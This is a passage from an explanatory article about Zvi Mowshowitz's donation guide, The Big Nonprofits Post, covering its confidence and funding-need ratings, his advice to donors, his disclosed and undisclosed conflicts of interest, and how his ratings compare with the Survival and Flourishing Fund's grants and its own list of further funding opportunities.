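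In 2025, by contrast, the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The track had over four times as much money that year, but MIRI's share still rose from under 2% to 11%. Most of MIRI's money was a matching pledge, conditional on outside donations, which partly answers the worry about replacing money that MIRI could raise elsewhere.

### The Charter Cities Institute

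The Charter Cities Institute helps create new cities with their own laws and institutions. In 2021 Mowshowitz liked the idea but thought economic growth alone was outside SFF's mission of improving the long-term future. He wanted cities that would allow valuable things rich countries prevent. His test was whether they would permit challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. The institute's staff told him this wasn't what they did, and he praised their honesty.

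SFF's new objectives had strengthened the institute's case by 2024, when the Freedom Track recommended the $119,000 grant that two recommenders disendorsed. A charter city is one way for a self-governing territory to try different rules, so an application that had been outside the mission in 2021 could now be one of the few that directly fit the track's purpose.

Mowshowitz still had his reservation about the institute. In his 2024 guide, he called it a great choice for people who value charter cities and don't think transformational AI is coming, a group that excludes him. In 2025 he still wished it would focus more on letting people do things that regulation blocks elsewhere. He had promised to move freedom-focused applications up his ranking, so he could have been responsible for some of the $119,000, but he may equally have left the grant to his two colleagues.

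## How the round became the first Big Nonprofits Post

Before the 2024 round, Mowshowitz had no great places to suggest to people who wanted to donate towards making AI safer. By the end of it, he knew of far more organizations he liked than his budget could cover, so he turned what he had learned into *The Big Nonprofits Post*, which has 74 entries. His write-up of the 2021 round had been mainly about SFF's process and secondarily about the organizations.

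### From application notes to published entries

In his account of the round, published about a week before the guide, Zvi Mowshowitz promised a "purely positive" list. If he didn't have enough helpful things to say about a charity, he would say nothing. He had tried to contact everyone involved, and he gave applicants a week to withdraw or send him new information, such as a change in how much money they needed. Several withdrew after he wrote about them.

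Some entries still show that they came from the SFF round. The one for Speculative Technologies, which runs fellowships on nanomachines and other hardware, quotes a note in which Mowshowitz asked himself whether it was unfair to say donors should fund Eric Drexler first. The German Primate Center's entry covers a single proposal to create primates from edited stem cells. Other entries contain later corrections. For example, Apart Research had pitched its AI safety hackathons to SFF, but later told him that it mostly runs longer research programmes.

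He worked quickly and made mistakes. He first listed the AI Futures Project under the wrong name and without contact details, and a reader who wanted to donate couldn't find it. He also wrote that a grant to Roman Yampolskiy's lab at the University of Louisville would let Yampolskiy pursue a PhD. In the 2025 edition, he wrote that the money was for the lab and that Yampolskiy wanted to support PhD students.

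### What an omission means

Most SFF applicants aren't in the guide. An applicant may be missing because it withdrew, because Mowshowitz lacked the time to look at it, or because he had nothing good to say about it, and readers can't tell which. He may never have heard of a group that didn't apply.

He acknowledges that an omission is still some evidence against an organization, though how much depends on how many good applicants he left out. For example, if 100 organizations applied and he liked 50 but listed only 40, because the other ten withdrew or he ran out of time, he would like ten of the 60 unlisted organizations, or one in six. If he listed only 25, he would like 25 of the 75 unlisted ones, or one in three. He doesn't say how many good applicants he left out, so readers can't work out the real figure. It would be a mistake to drop a charity one already knows well only because it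 isn't in the guide.

### The two ratings

Each entry has a confidence level. High means Mowshowitz has enough information to be confident the organization is "at least a good pick". Medium and low mean he is less sure that giving to it is wise, so donors should do more of their own research. Even a low rating is "high praise", because most applicants got no entry.

The other rating is for how much money an organization could use:

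- **Low:** less than about $250,000 would probably fund it fully.
- **Medium:** between about $250,000 and $2 million could plausibly fund it fully.
- **High:** it could probably make good use of more than about $2 million.

By these definitions, 11 entries needed a low amount, 44 a medium amount and 16 a high amount. The other three, including METR, needed nothing at the time. A reader of the 2025 edition objected that this scale could mislead people who skim. A charity with a budget of $200,000 that will close next month without donations rates low, while one with secure finances and a $5 million expansion plan rates high. The scale measures how much money an organization can absorb, so donors have to find out separately how urgently the organization needs it.

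The entries divide by category and confidence as follows.

| Category in the 2024 guide | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's own projects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Non-technical AI research and education | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| AI policy and diplomacy | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Machine-learning alignment research | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
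| Other projects, including technology | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Biological risk | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Regranters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Talent funnels | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| **Total** | **33** | **20** | **21** | **74** |

A high confidence rating doesn't mean Mowshowitz thinks a group is likely to succeed. He gives one to Orthogonal, a small agent foundations group, although he calls it a long shot. He thinks ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a nuclear war, could have an enormous effect, but he rates his confidence in it as medium because he couldn't resolve his doubts without a lot more work.

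The ratings also depend on whom he already knew. He did little new investigation of machine-learning alignment groups but rated six of the 11 high. He tells readers to assume that any organization he didn't already know got less attention than it deserved. Some ratings seem to reflect his priorities as well as his evidence. He calls MATS very good at what it does but rates it medium, and he calls PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for new alignment researchers, a solid talent funnel but rates it low. For a donor who wants to fund training, his comments on these groups are probably a better guide than his ratings.

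### Advice to donors

Mowshowitz tells donors to rely on their own view of what matters and what would improve it, and to fund only people they think are making good changes effectively, whatever he thinks. This is why he could list Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, although he thinks an outright pause is nowhere near the best policy. He admires its members for saying what they believe, and tells donors who disagree with the group that they have better options.

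He thinks the best place to give is wherever a donor has local knowledge. If a project is easy to understand and obviously excellent, someone has probably funded it already. The easily understood projects that still need money tend to be the ones other donors looked at and passed over. But if a donor knows that a project lacks funding only because others haven't heard of it, the gift is much more likely to make a difference.

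The same argument counts against his own list, since SFF's recommenders had already had the chance to fund most of these groups. He would presumably answer that the panel ran out of money before it had funded every good applicant. That is a reasonable answer for 2024, but the guide is still no substitute for knowing something that other donors don't.

He also recommends giving individuals unconditional grants and letting them do whatever they think best. Having to apply for money and justify one's work is a distraction at best, and it can push people towards work that is easy to explain. His example is his own blog, which anonymous donors support without trying to influence it. Such grants depend heavily on the donor's judgment of the person, so they suit a donor who has known the recipient for years better than one choosing from a list. SFF can't easily make them, because it requires individuals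 to have a sponsoring organization.

His last piece of general advice is that donors should not think only about what the next dollar will do. Suppose two charities each have $300,000, a main programme that costs $300,000 and a minor one that costs $200,000. One pays for its main programme and asks donors to fund the minor one. The other pays for the minor programme, puts the remaining $100,000 towards the main one and asks donors for the missing $200,000. A donor who considers only the next dollar will give to the second charity, and so reward it for putting its best work at risk.

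Mowshowitz wants donors to reward past achievements too, and not to make trusted people prove their worth again every year. This conflicts somewhat with the S-process, in which recommenders estimate the value of the next dollar, though a recommender can raise a charity's value curve to reward good work. One small donor won't change how charities behave, so the advice makes most sense for large donors, or for people who expect many others to reason as they do.

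Mowshowitz wants people giving a lot to research their gifts properly. He worries that people giving a little will put off choosing until they give nothing, so he tells them not to hold out for a perfect choice.

### Why the ratings differ from the grants

The ratings are for donations from outside SFF, so they aren't a record of Mowshowitz's own grants. Six organizations rated high got money in the round but none from the Freedom Track: Palisade Research, Timaeus, Apollo Research, Simplex, SaferAI and The Future Society.

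Palisade demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to decision makers. Mowshowitz thought few people were doing this and trusted its leader, Jeffrey Ladish. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $586,000 for Palisade from the Main Track, including $230,000 that speculators had already given it. A Freedom Track recommender could therefore admire Palisade and still prefer to give the next $1,000 to another organization.

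Timaeus studies what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz calls it a "slam dunk" for donors who want to fund that kind of research, and cites praise from researchers he respects. But such research was a low priority for him as a recommender. The Main Track gave Timaeus $343,000.

The Freedom Track also funded organizations that rate only medium, giving $170,000 to AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research and $113,000 to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

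Regranters are the clearest case, since he refused to fund them through SFF but lists six for other donors, partly because they can make small, well-targeted grants. He is still cautious about most of them. He says he doesn't know whether the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly funds individuals working on AI risk, is fair to outsiders or favors members of the effective altruism movement.

For a large sum, Mowshowitz's preferred regranter is SFF itself, the only one he rates high. The applicants and recommenders are already doing the work, so SFF could give out more money with little extra effort. But it is bad at making small grants to individuals. By 2025, he was explaining that SFF doesn't accept ordinary donations and looks instead for partners who will put at least $250,000 into a round.

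### Conflicts of interest

The guide opens with Mowshowitz's own projects, under the heading "Organizations that Are Literally Me". Balsa Research, which he founded to work on US policy, is trying to get the Jones Act repealed, which restricts shipping between US ports to American vessels. He rates both Balsa and his blog high, though he says the blog doesn't need money.

That conflict is obvious, but the Balsa entry doesn't mention the 2024 round. SFF's table shows $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute, all from the Freedom Track. Balsa had already received $10,000 of this as a speculation grant. The rule that had stopped Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone would also have stopped him from funding Balsa. If the panel applied it, the money came from Nell Watson, the anonymous third member or both.

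The guide also includes Watson's own project, Psychosecurity Ethics, with a high rating. The entry names its leader as "Neil Watson", presumably a misspelling, and doesn't mention that Watson was one of Mowshowitz's two colleagues on the track. Mowshowitz may not have been free to disclose this at the time.

Both of the publicly named Freedom Track recommenders led projects that only the Freedom Track funded. The two grants total $71,000, about 2% of the track's money, and there is no sign that anyone broke a rule or made a bargain. The third member could have funded both. Still, standing aside is a weaker safeguard on a panel of three, because the decision falls to two people who have discussed applications for months with the person standing aside.

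Mowshowitz is more open in the guide about his ties to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and an event venue in Berkeley. He discloses that he is on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), formerly Lightcone's parent organization. He also says his writing appears on LessWrong and that he has known everyone involved for a long time. He rates Lightcone high, and in 2025 he named it his top choice across all categories.

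He also discloses that the Good Ancestor Foundation, which prepares for disasters such as nuclear war and solar flares, helps arrange the funding for his work. He cites this as one sign that it makes good decisions. The foundation isn't in SFF's table. Good Ancestors Policy, which got $171,000 from the Main Track, is a separate organization.

He also tells readers that he is a regranter for Manifund, which lets selected people give away its money, and that donors can entrust money to him through it. He rates Manifund only medium, but five of his 33 high ratings go to Balsa, the blog, Lightcone, the Good Ancestor Foundation and SFF. He may well know their work because of his ties to them, but a donor can't separate that knowledge from loyalty and would do better to judge these five on other evidence.

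### SFF's own list for other donors

SFF based its own suggestions for other donors on simulations with an extra $5 million and an extra $10 million. It divided the extra money among the recommenders in proportion to how much Tallinn valued each one's judgment. SFF listed an organization only if it would get at least $100,000 more, or at least 10% of its original request.

With the extra $5 million, 25 organizations pass this test, compared with 54 with $10 million. The listed amounts total about $2.9 million and $8.1 million respectively, and most of the rest presumably went to organizations below the threshold. An organization listed at zero may therefore have been allocated a modest amount. For example, the AI Futures Project is listed at zero in the $5 million simulation and $80,000 in the $10 million one, but it may have been allocated a few tens of thousands of dollars in the first.

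| | Confidence in Mowshowitz's guide | With $5 million more | With $10 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Medium | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| Palisade Research | High | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| Eisenstat Research | High | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| AI Futures Project | High | $0 | $80,000 |
| Topos Institute | High | $0 | $70,000 |
| MIRI | High | not listed | not listed |

SFF's list draws on the whole panel's judgments and suggests amounts, but gives no reasons. Mowshowitz gives reasons that a donor can disagree with, but they are one person's, and he looked at many of the organizations only briefly. The two are most useful together. Palisade does well in both, while SFF's list shows that the panel as a whole was much less keen on further funding for MIRI than Mowshowitz's rating suggests.

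The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* includes no such list for earlier rounds. SFF published another list the following year in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

### Later editions

Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track again in 2025 and then published a second edition, which drew on both rounds and covered some groups that had applied to neither. He also put the list on a website where donors can sort it by mission, confidence and funding needed.

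The second edition was harder to get into. He left out any organization he considered a poor use of extra money even within its own field, so readers can infer a little more from an omission than they could in 2024. He also lowered his confidence somewhat in groups he hadn't looked at since then.

Several ratings changed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy rose from medium to high, partly because he had seen more of its leader's work. SaferAI fell from high to low because its founder was leaving after the round. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, fell from medium to low. He worried that it was too large and asked for too little, and that Britain might have limited influence elsewhere.

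Ratings and grants still differed. Mowshowitz still rated PIBBSS low, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a Freedom Track recommendation of $1,002,000 for it, nearly all as a matching pledge. He did disclose that he had ranked one group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which studies how AI agents interact, "very highly" in the 2025 round. The Freedom Track recommended $689,000 for it, and he raised its rating to high.

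He expected employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to have much more money to give soon, and advised them to compare notes with people they trust and be wary of letting large foundations decide for them. He also warned them that fundraisers might target them. He says Tallinn set up SFF largely so that he could truthfully tell people he didn't control his donations.

Mowshowitz served as a recommender again in 2026 but did not publish a third edition of the guide. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that he hadn't had time to update it. He instead gave a shorter account of his top picks, focusing on Lightcone Commons, and reprinted a fundraising letter from Balsa. Balsa's need for funding had been rated low in 2024, but it was now trying to raise $650,000.

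It is unclear how much money the guide has moved, because neither edition reports any donations that resulted from it. Balsa received enough money to expand in late 2025, but this could have happened without the guide. At least one person, the reader who couldn't find the AI Futures Project, tried to use the guide to donate.
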